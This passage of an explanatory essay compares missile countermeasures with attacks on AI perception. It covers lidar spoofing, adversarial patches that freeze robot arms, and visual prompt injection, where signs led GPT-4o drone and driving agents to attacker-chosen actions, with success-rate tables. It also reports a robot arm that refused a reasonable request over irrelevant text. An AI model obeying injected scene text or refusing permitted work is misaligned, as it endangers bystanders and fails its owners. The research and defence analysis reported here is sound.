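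An attack can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many robots work out how far they have moved by matching each lidar scan with the one before. Earlier attacks on this method often failed in cities and indoors, where many real features help the matching. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) had more success there in *D-SLAMSpoof*, using false points that change in a coordinated way from scan to scan. They also propose a defence that compares the lidar result with readings from the vehicle's motion sensors, which do not rely on light. In their tests, it detected the attacks and reduced the position error.

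*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that plain mirrors can make lidar miss an object or register one in the wrong place, so an attacker may not need a laser. Some defences treat a lidar object that the camera cannot confirm as a sign of attack, on the assumption that such disagreements are rare. But reflective surfaces are common on streets, so a system that flagged every disagreement might raise many false alarms.

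*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces the steps by which a false point cloud can lead to an accident. An attack that removes an object from the lidar data can cause an accident only if the vehicle gives lidar more weight than its other sensors, the attack continues with little interruption, and the missing object is close enough to matter. The chance of a crash is therefore lower than a high success rate against a sensor or a detection model suggests.

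### Glare without an attacker

Sunlight can saturate a camera, as a laser can. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a driver has to supervise, copes with sun glare. The system relies on cameras, and Tesla began removing the forward radar from its cars in 2021.

The inquiry began in October 2024 with four crashes in poor visibility and about 2.4 million cars, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), from China's Xinhua news agency. By July 2026 it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million cars. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays an article by the American site Electrek, reports that sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras in the crashes. The inquiry is now at the engineering analysis stage, after which the regulator either closes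 a case or pushes for a recall.

On 2 July the regulator asked Tesla for further information, including everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The regulator suspects that the document shows what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of a camera-only system. Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face daily fines. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article of 5 December, discusses the inquiry without mentioning an outcome, which is weak evidence that the case was still open.

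On the same day in July, the regulator closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking by Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

The engineering analysis will need to establish whether radar would have prevented the nine crashes. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that conflicting signals from different sensors confuse a system and can make it less safe. The results from thermal cameras give this argument some support, since a second sensor can introduce its own errors. But radar does not depend on visible light, so it is unaffected by glare that saturates a camera.

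The inquiry also covers how the system warns the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for reduced performance from red to yellow and removed its sound. A camera system can detect saturation, but the driver benefits only if the car then slows down or gives a warning that is hard to miss.

### How far the comparison holds

Saturation works almost the same way in cameras as in seekers, because every detector has a maximum reading. The main difference is that a camera may lose only part of its picture, whereas a seeker with a single detector loses its whole signal.

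Like a missile's seeker, a car's camera can register something different from what people see. The difference matters more in a car, because a supervising driver could overrule a camera that misreads a stop sign but has no reason to suspect an error when the sign looks normal. A missile has nobody on board to correct it. Sun glare affects both the driver and the camera, so the driver has some warning that the camera may not be working properly.

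Targeted mislabelling has no counterpart in an early seeker, because the seeker has no categories. A countermeasure can give it a false direction but cannot make it classify one kind of object as another. Later seekers that reject flares have in effect two categories, target and decoy, and a flare with an aircraft's infrared colours ends up in the wrong one. One of the models that Zimmer and colleagues attacked distinguishes 43 kinds of German traffic sign, so an attacker can try to choose which wrong label it outputs. The history of flares is little help in predicting how hard this will be, and in the experiments the difficulty varied with the signs. In simulation, getting one speed limit labelled as another was usually easier than getting a stop sign labelled as a speed limit.

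## When an AI agent acts on what it sees

A vision model's error, such as a misread speed limit, does harm only when a car's planner, a robot arm or a program that clicks buttons acts on it. Missiles have always acted on their seekers' output, since the signal goes straight to the fins.

### What a loop corrects and what it does not

While a missile is in flight, its seeker measures the direction of a source, its fins turn the missile, and the turn changes what the seeker measures next. Engineers call this repeating cycle a closed loop, and it corrects errors of movement well. If a gust pushes the missile aside, the next measurement shows the deviation and the fins correct it.

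The loop cannot correct an error about where the target is. Suppose a robot's hand is 10 cm to the left of a cup and each step halves the distance the robot measures. The hand will be 5 cm away after one step, then 2.5, then 1.25, and later steps will correct an inaccurate first movement. Now suppose a pattern on the table makes the robot locate the cup 6 cm to the right of its true position. The same loop will bring the hand just as smoothly to a point 6 cm past the cup. Likewise, a missile that nobody can recall gets closer to a flare when it steers accurately towards it.

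A driving system works in stages. One part finds the objects around the car, another plans a path, and a third steers and brakes. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of attacks on vehicles and robots, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out that each stage takes the previous one's output as its input, with little or no human checking in between, so a later stage can amplify an early error. However, one misread frame often changes nothing, because a new picture arrives a fraction of a second later. The dangerous errors last for many frames or trigger an action that the car cannot take back, such as hard braking in front of a lorry. A driver who supervises the system can overrule it if the mistake is visible in time, but a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to do so.

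A vision-language-action model controls a robot directly. It takes camera pictures and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the bread in the basket", and outputs movements of the arm and hand. An error changes the scene the model has to work with. If the hand knocks over a glass, the next picture shows the glass lying on its side, and the model has to continue from a situation that its training may hardly have covered. Someone watching nearby can stop the robot and set the glass upright.

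An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot. A wrong click opens the wrong page, and the agent bases its next decision on that page. The back button undoes many of these errors, but not a payment or a sent message. The owner can interrupt at any time, but people use these agents so that they don't have to watch. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its demonstrations included formatting legal documents and navigating the website of the Texas vehicle-licensing office (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). OpenAI advertised the speed of this work, but the faster an agent works, the less time its owner has to catch a mistake.

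Agents can therefore be fire-and-forget to different degrees. Human supervision does little good if the error looks normal or the action is over before anyone reacts. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that control robots, mentions long delays between commands as a current limitation. The delays give a bystander more time to step in, but they also make the robot slow to react to changes.

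### Agents on production lines and in tests

Robots run by such models have reached working factories, though only for trials. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the workflow.

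The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or whether the robot kept pace with the line. At that rate, about one attempt in 25 fails even when nobody is attacking the robot, so a plant that used it would need a way to catch errors.

General-purpose language models can control robots too. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several models a simulated humanoid with a head camera and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

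The models' skill varied sharply by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got all the laundry into the washing machine.

The robotics company XDOF tests models on real robot arms, repeating each of 16 two-armed tasks 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. One task requires the robot to follow a hidden instruction on a red sticky note. Developers therefore measure obedience to text in the scene as a skill and try to improve it.

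### Patches against robot arms

Several groups have shown on real robots that adversarial patches work on vision-language-action models. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test on a robot arm running OpenVLA, an openly available model, with a printed patch fixed in the arm's workspace in view of an overhead camera. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. Success fell from 72 to 12 per cent on the first task and from 58 to 8 per cent on the second. The patch faced the camera almost squarely, which favours the attacker.

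A robot that fails 28 or 42 per cent of the time without an attack may be easy to disturb, and any unfamiliar object on the table might make it fail more often. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) controls for this in its attacks on OpenVLA, using a standard set of simulated tasks. The model failed in 23.5 per cent of trials with nothing added and in 39.5 per cent with an ordinary patch that no search had tuned. Patches designed without access to the model's internals raised the failure rate to 86.0 per cent in the simulated setting and 79.3 per cent in the physical one. With white-box access, every trial failed. An unfamiliar picture therefore does some damage alone, but the search for an effective pattern adds about 40 percentage points or more.

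In the same study, a real robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when the researchers slid a printed patch into view. The arm moved to a position they had chosen in advance and stayed there. When they took the patch away, the arm went back to the bread, and when they put the patch back, the arm froze again. The arm could resume its task because the bread and basket were still in front of the camera. A flare's effect usually outlasts the flare, because by the time a missile has followed one, the aircraft is often out of its view.

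Other work examines what the attacker has to know and where the patch has to be. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports patches that also disrupt models not used in their design. On a real robot, the patches caused failures wherever the researchers placed them, but three runs of each of three tasks are too few to give a useful failure rate. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by where they place a reusable patch, so the same print can disrupt different tasks.

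These attacks mostly make a robot fail or stop, which is roughly what a dazzler or flare does to a missile. A patch doesn't have to mean anything to have this effect.

### Signs that agents follow

In visual prompt injection, an attacker places text or images in a scene or on a screen, and an AI agent follows them as instructions. People can often read the text as easily as the machine can. The attack works because the model reads the words correctly and then acts on them, so it does not depend on an obscure weakness in the model's perception.

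The most detailed test is by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*. They attacked agents built on two multimodal language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the freely available InternVL2.5. The agents had three jobs:

- A drone had to make an emergency landing and choose the safer of two roofs.
- A driving agent had to choose an action from its cameras' pictures, for instance at a crossing with pedestrians.
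- A police drone had to find a particular patrol car.

A small robot car in a corridor provided a fourth test. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the right command was to stop.

The attackers had no access to the models' internals, but they knew the agent's task and standing instructions and could test signs on the models beforehand. Because an attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will see, a program searched for wording and colours that worked across many pictures. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without the sign. The first three rows come from pictures that were not used in the search.

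| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the patrol car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the other vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer even when there was no sign, so in the driving task the sign raised the rate of that answer by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without a sign, so the signs caused nearly all its errors. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was the easier target on new pictures because it is better at reading text. If that is right, a more capable model can be easier to attack in this way. By contrast, a more capable seeker was generally harder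 to fool with flares.

Holding up a sign did not always work. In two examples, the driving agent saw a sign telling it to proceed but still stopped for the pedestrians. Changing the colours made one of those signs effective. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white or similar colours succeeded against GPT-4o 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent after the search had also adjusted the colours. Poorly chosen words in adjusted colours succeeded only 6.3 per cent of the time, so meaning mattered more than appearance. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could also work, so bystanders might not understand what a sign is for.

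In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested robots indoors. They tried 20 attack texts on robots that a multimodal model directs to sort objects, with three scene arrangements and three phrasings of the user's command. Some texts gave the robot a new task, and others were written to look like messages from someone in authority.

How the text reaches the model also affects the result. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes text that an attacker inserts into the task instruction, which requires access to the computer system, from text that the robot picks up from its surroundings, which requires only a printed notice. The researchers added the second kind directly to the robot's observations instead of photographing it, and they describe their success rates as an upper bound because a real camera would misread some notices. The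 survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists an attack called RIPA that reaches robots through speech and lidar data as well as text in view. Many of the attacks it lists have run only in simulation.

None of these experiments involved an agent that operates a computer, so their success rates do not apply to one. Attacking such an agent looks easier in some ways. A screenshot shows text without glare, distance or poor printing. Strangers also write much of what the agent has to read, including product reviews, advertisements and emails. The grocery assistant, for example, has to read text that other people wrote to compare two brands of coffee.

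### Redirecting a machine or giving it a new task

A missile's seeker has one built-in goal, to steer the missile towards an infrared source. Flares and lamps can misdirect the missile, but they cannot give it a different kind of task. An AI agent gets its goal from words, so text in its camera's view can change that goal. The models that Burbano and colleagues attacked convert the picture and the user's text into the same kind of numbers, which a language model processes together. That format does not determine whose words carry authority, so the model has to learn this in training and may learn it imperfectly.

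The main difference between attacking an infrared seeker and attacking an AI agent is that the attacker may be able to replace the agent's goal. An attack on a seeker has to work with the goal its designers chose. Burbano and colleagues illustrate the possibility with a police drone searching for a getaway car. A person on the street holds up a sign telling the drone to give up and restart, and it falls to the ground.

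That example is a drawing, however, and the experiments show something narrower. In the landing test, the sign labelled the dangerous roof as safe. The drone was still looking for a safe roof, so its goal had not changed. In the patrol-car test, the sign labelled a civilian car as a police car. Both signs are decoys made of words, similar in method to flares. The driving signs are closer to orders, since their text was an instruction to go ahead or turn. But the agent could choose only among a few driving actions, and it justified a dangerous turn as following the traffic signals. The sorting experiments test a change of goal more directly, because their texts assign a new task.

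So some of the high success rates in the table are evidence that agents treat the text on signs as true, rather than evidence that a scene can change what an agent tries to do. This matters for defence because a rule against taking orders from strangers would not stop an agent from accepting a false statement about a roof.

Designers cannot simply stop agents from reading text in their surroundings. Road workers direct traffic with handheld signs, and a car that ignored them would be dangerous. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm, running on GPT-4o, that ignored a relevant sign in one trial and reacted to irrelevant text in another. In the first, a user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. The arm went to move the rabbit anyway. In the second, the researchers placed an artwork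 nearby that happened to contain the words "stop look around". The agent raised a false safety alert and refused a reasonable request.

These are two selected cases, and the researchers' own system handled both correctly. But they show why the problem is harder than rejecting flares. A seeker can ignore every flare because flares never carry information the missile needs, but an agent needs to read some signs, such as the one warning of wet paint. It therefore has to judge which words matter to its task and whether to trust them.

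### Context, memory and a second look

Unlike an early seeker, an agent can notice that a sign makes no sense, remember what its owner asked for, look again from another angle, or ask a person. The experiments give only limited support to the objection that these abilities make the comparison unfair.

GPT-4o sometimes stopped for pedestrians despite a sign, which suggests that agents use context. The robot-car test suggests that noticing a danger is not enough. GPT-4o's written explanation included the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but it still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested "it is safe to move forward". The model gave the danger too little weight. An early seeker could not fail like this because it had no way to represent the danger.

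Memory and feedback help with ordinary errors. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a test in which researchers removed parts of a robot-control system one at a time. With its full history, the system put blocks into a box in all four layouts tried. Without the history, it succeeded in two; in the other two, it picked the block up and then kept repeating the same failed movement. When the researchers removed feedback on how far each movement had missed, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Nobody was attacking the robot, so the test does not show that memory would protect it from a misleading sign.

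Memory could prolong an attack. The models in Artificial Analysis' test carried their own notes from practice into new scenes. An agent that copied a false instruction into such notes might follow it long after the sign was gone. The frozen robot arm, by contrast, recovered as soon as the patch left its view. Experiments would be needed to show whether injected text persists in this way.

A second look helps most when errors are independent. If a model misreads an ordinary scene one time in ten, at random, two independent looks will both be wrong only once in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). But a sign that misleads the model nine times in ten is still there for the second look. Both looks would be wrong 81 per cent of the time even if the errors were independent, and this could rise to 90 per cent because the same sign causes both.

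Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a complete simulated flight in which the height, angle and lighting kept changing. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it went there in 92 per cent of runs. The changing view did not prevent the error, just as repeated measurements do not prevent a flare from diverting a missile.

A separate check does better. Samarakoon and colleagues added a two-stage verification to their sorting robots, and it was 85 to 100 per cent effective, depending on the model. It presumably helps because the second stage does not simply repeat the first. They tested it on only 20 texts, though, and an attacker who knew about the check could write others.

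Newer models may also resist better. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 were already old by late 2026, so the rates in the table should not be applied to current agents. Google DeepMind reported 99.5 per cent resistance to harmful instructions for Gemini 4 Argon, up from 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. It also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark of unsafe requests disguised as routine ones. 凤凰网 presents the 99.5 per cent as a score on that benchmark, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) points out that the company did not identify it as one. The figure is for Argon, which helped to develop the new robot model through simulation, and not for the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. A disguised request is also a different test from a sign on the wall, because the attacker is the person giving the order. With a sign, the agent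 has to tell its owner's order from a stranger's.

The evidence is weakest on whether it helps for an agent to ask a person. The agents in *CHAI* could only choose a roof, choose a driving action or answer yes or no, so they had no way to ask. The robot arm that stopped for an artwork did in effect turn to its user, but nothing was wrong, and people soon learn to dismiss false alarms. A useful question would also have to include the facts the person needs to decide. If the drone asked its operator to approve a landing and reported only that a roof was marked as safe, the operator would have no more reason to refuse than the drone did. A picture showing the debris on the roof would let the operator judge the landing without relying on the sign.

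## How much adversarial attacks matter outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Someone who wanted a car to miss a stop sign would not need to compute a pattern, because putting a bag over the sign would also work. Experts disagree about how much attacks optimised by computer search add to the simple tricks people have always used. The answer affects what developers should defend against, because training a model to resist invisible changes does little to stop attackers who cover signs.

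### The knocked-over stop sign

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that attackers can use plain tricks instead of subtle changes to an image. The team included Justin Gilmer, who had helped to invent the adversarial patch, and Ian Goodfellow, who had proposed the linearity explanation. They found that more than fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a picture at random and may change it only slightly. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing case.

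Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past a program that recognises copyrighted video, but viewers will put up with a badly cropped picture. An intruder facing both a face-recognition camera and a guard would prefer a disguise that fools both. An attacker can knock over a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

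Gilmer and colleagues argued that attackers have more options than the defence papers allowed for. A model that resists every tiny change can still fail against a large, obvious one.

The stop sign example also favours Gilmer and colleagues' argument. Drivers notice a sign that is lying on the ground or covered with a bag, and a road crew will put a fallen sign back up. Drivers could not see the infrared patterns that made a model misread speed limits. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but they do not think an attacker needs this advantage.

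### RAND's tests of 2022

Zhang and colleagues examined the same question for the US military in a 2022 RAND report. They used models that were simple even then, so the report's success rates are out of date, but its arguments about distance and cost hold up better.

In its scenario, one side hides a valuable vehicle while the other searches for it with aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio messages. This produces more data than people can go through, so AI systems search it and people check what the systems find. If the AI misses the vehicle, people may never notice it.

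The first experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with five levels of knowledge of it.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
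| Neither | 18% |

Without an attack, the network classified 73 per cent of the pictures correctly. Keeping it completely secret from the attacker raised its accuracy under attack by only 10 percentage points, and it would be useless with or without that secrecy. The researchers suspected that the black-box attack did so well because CIFAR-10 pictures are very alike, which makes it easy to train a good substitute model. But when they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an attacker with a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent.

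These seemingly alarming results came from tests in which the attacker could alter every pixel directly. For a more realistic test, the researchers drove a Jeep around high desert and filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They put printed patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. The patches came from white-box attacks on three detection models, which gave the attacker the best possible chance.

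When the researchers pasted the patches into pictures digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Outdoors, the printed patches worked only at low altitude. Above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could not resolve the pattern clearly, and the effect disappeared. Surveillance aircraft fly far higher than that, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against them, which is too large for a vehicle to carry.

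The report adds that even a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would not hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the model would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to follow it. The report acknowledges that this assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. Because the same patch appears in every frame, the detections might instead come in clusters with long gaps between them.

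### When the crude trick worked better

For radar, the researchers simulated metal reflectors that appear as bright spots in the picture. Reflectors placed on vehicles cut a model's detection score from 57 to 32 out of 100, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on pictures with reflectors, it scored 56. The bright spots would also draw attention to their location. A transmitter that sends false radar signals could fool people as well as software, so Zhang and colleagues saw no reason for an attacker to use a pattern that fools only the software.

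Simple distortions beat optimised attacks most clearly in tests on recorded speech. A program that identifies speakers by voice was right 82 per cent of the time on average. An optimised attack, which adds static too faint to hear, lowered its accuracy to 70 per cent. Ordinary static lowered it to 56 per cent, and a slight reduction in recording quality lowered it to 32 per cent.

That comparison was unfair to the optimised attack. Its inventors had designed it to make a program transcribe the wrong words, but the RAND team tested it on speaker recognition. It succeeded at its intended task every time when the altered recording was fed directly into the computer, but failed when the recording was played aloud and sent by radio. By the time the report appeared, other researchers had a black-box attack on speaker recognition that worked over the air in 70 to 100 per cent of laboratory trials.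 Zhang and colleagues wrote that such attacks might be close to practical use.

### Several sensors and the Uber crash

The report's other reason for not being alarmed was that its hypothetical searcher uses three kinds of sensor, and a printed patch does not affect radar or a radio receiver. But Zhang and colleagues did not attack a system that combined sensors, and their evidence on how to combine them comes from an accident.

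On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, its software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact.

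According to RAND, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would also have been wrong. RAND's report recommends that a system keep tracking an object even when its label is in doubt. Uber later made such a change, and American accident investigators reported that it would have prevented the collision.

The report is optimistic about combining sensors but pessimistic about the simplest way of doing it. The heat attacks on cars' thermal cameras support this pessimism, because they also fooled models that had an ordinary camera to rely on.

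RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a lot about the model, has no practical way to get the pattern in front of the sensor, and usually has a cheaper method. RAND's researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original papers had shown only their best examples.

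How much adversarial attacks matter outside the laboratory depends largely on the distance between the camera and its target. A camera on a robot arm or a car is a few metres from the objects it must recognise, so an adversarial patch can be small. The conclusion is sound for surveillance from high altitude, but it should not reassure operators of warehouse robots.

### A pattern that worked on unfamiliar vehicles

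The best evidence for the other side in a military setting is a 2024 study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf. They used videos of nine vehicles, from a pickup truck to a tank, filmed from a kilometre or more away. They computed one faint pattern from pictures of two of the vehicles and laid it over videos of the other seven.

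| Camera | Detection score without pattern | With pattern | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both finding a vehicle and naming it correctly. In a related test, a pattern computed at a single distance also worked at all the other distances and reduced the score by 89 per cent on average. Random noise of the same strength reduced it by less than 1 per cent, so the effect came from the particular pattern. An attacker would therefore not need pictures of every vehicle they wanted to hide.

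The TNO pattern was never physically in the field, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Jeep trials, in which the patches failed at a distance. Van Lier and colleagues added the pattern to the video after recording, so it did not shrink as the vehicle got further away. To do the same, a real attacker would need full knowledge of the model and access to the camera or its output. Van Lier and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely in a well-protected military system, but serious if it happened. RAND had left out such break-ins because an intruder with that access can do more harm in other ways.

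The patterns also carried over poorly between sensors. A pattern computed for daytime infrared reduced the score by 39 per cent at night and by 29 per cent in visible light, and one computed for visible light hardly affected infrared. This supports RAND's advice to use several kinds of sensor.

### Attacks on cars that people can buy

Tests on commercial products are more informative than either side's scenarios. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that signs designed without access to the car's model consistently fooled one commercial system on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four car models from leading brands. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to keep the cars from detecting the signs.

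In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. But in the other two combinations the attack worked every time, even though the inventors of one had reported a success rate below 20 per cent when it was transferred to other models. A car can therefore be highly vulnerable to a particular attack even when the average success rate is low.

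Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is that once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car gets ten separate looks at a sign and a sticker defeats each look 90 per cent of the time. The sticker has to succeed all ten times, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. A fake sign needs to succeed only once, so even if it fools the car on just 10 per cent of looks, its chance over ten looks is 1 − 0.35, or 65 per cent.

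The memory that protects a car against hidden signs also makes the car easier to fool with false ones. Wang and colleagues proved in general that, with such a memory, hiding a sign is at least as hard as faking one. Their tests on the real cars covered only hiding, as did RAND's study, so both may understate the risk from attacks that resemble flares.

### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite pictures showed tyres laid over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine. According to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, the likely reason was a Ukrainian missile called Neptune, which had just become able to strike targets on land. It flies to the area by satellite navigation, then compares the view from an infrared imaging seeker with a stored picture. Missiles of this kind generally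 abort the attack if they find no match, and tyres would break up the aircraft's outline. The timing fits this explanation, because drones had attacked the base repeatedly before any tyres appeared. Crews have to remove the tyres before each flight, and the rubber burns easily.

A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres in a public discussion of AI. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In the quoted remarks, she was describing vision models in general, to illustrate how slowly armed forces retrain them, and did not report that any missile had missed. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) nevertheless presented her remarks as American confirmation of its theory. It is not publicly known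 whether the tyres have ever saved a bomber.

Tyres are camouflage, since they make an aircraft harder to recognise. They are not decoys, because they do not give the missile anything else to hit, unlike the outlines of bombers that Russia has also painted on the tarmac. Whether the tyres count as an adversarial example depends on the seeker and on the definition. If the seeker compares pictures by a fixed rule, there is no trained model to fool. If it uses a trained model, the tyres fit the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues prefer, which covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. They do not fit RAND's definition, which covers only attacks that themselves use AI techniques.

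Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an adversarial attack. Tyres are evidence that attackers can do without adversarial attacks if we use RAND's definition, but the broader definition makes them an adversarial attack already in use.

Since May 2026 Russia has also painted trucks in bold white stripes or swirls, apparently against Ukrainian drones that recognise targets with AI. This camouflage is called dazzle paint, after a First World War scheme for warships, and is unrelated to dazzlers. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained in his laboratory's news item *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (Radionavigation Lab, 2026) that the trucks no longer resemble the pictures the drone's model was trained on. He expected any one design to have a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the model on striped trucks. Newdick points out in *Russian Trucks Get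 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) that a drone could even learn to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

The paint also makes a truck easier for people to spot, and many drones still have a human operator. A Ukrainian drone commander quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* said his unit would hit the trucks however Russia painted them. He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right if a person is choosing the target.

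### What flares suggest about attackers

Flares are a useful test of Gilmer and colleagues' claim that attackers prefer plain methods, because armed forces have relied on them for decades. A flare is cheap compared with the aircraft it protects. Anyone nearby can see it, but this doesn't harm the crew, since nobody can correct a fire-and-forget missile after launch. This supports the claim. An attacker has little reason to be subtle when a machine acts alone, though an obvious trick loses much of its value when a person is watching, as with many drones.

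The same history gives less support to the idea that attackers will keep using simple methods. Armed forces relied on simple flares until seekers could reject them, then turned to more elaborate decoys and aimed lasers. If few people attack real systems with optimised patterns today, that may be because simple tricks still work. A developer who blocks those tricks should expect optimised ones next. Optimisation already makes attacks more effective in some experiments. In one, a search for better colours made signs much more effective at luring a drone onto a dangerous roof.

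Flares are a poorer guide to attacks on software that runs in identical copies on many machines. Missiles of one type also share a rule, so a flare that fools one AIM-9P should fool others, but each flare burns for seconds and helps one aircraft. A pattern is a file that anyone can print again. Suppose that knocking over a sign takes an attacker 10 invented units of effort and risk, while a pattern takes 1,000 to develop and 1 to put up at each sign. Knocking signs over then takes less in total for up to 111 signs, and the pattern takes less for any larger number. This assumes that the pattern works at every sign, which is plausible for cars with the same software but doubtful across different makes, given the results of Wang and colleagues.

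Repairs can spread as fast as attacks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update takes hours to install, and that an attack works only once if the defender notices it, because the defender can then train the model on that example. Moore worried that retraining could take six months, while the opponent could replace the tyres with something else in a day. The two estimates cover different work, since someone has to collect and label new pictures before there is an update to install.

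All of this can start only when someone notices the failure. When a missile chases a flare, the people who fired it can usually see it miss. A detector that overlooks a vehicle leaves no such sign, and RAND expected that how soon people discovered the failure would depend on luck and on how often they made spot checks. The history of flares does not show how long a hidden failure could last in thousands of machines running the same model.

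## Which defences carry over

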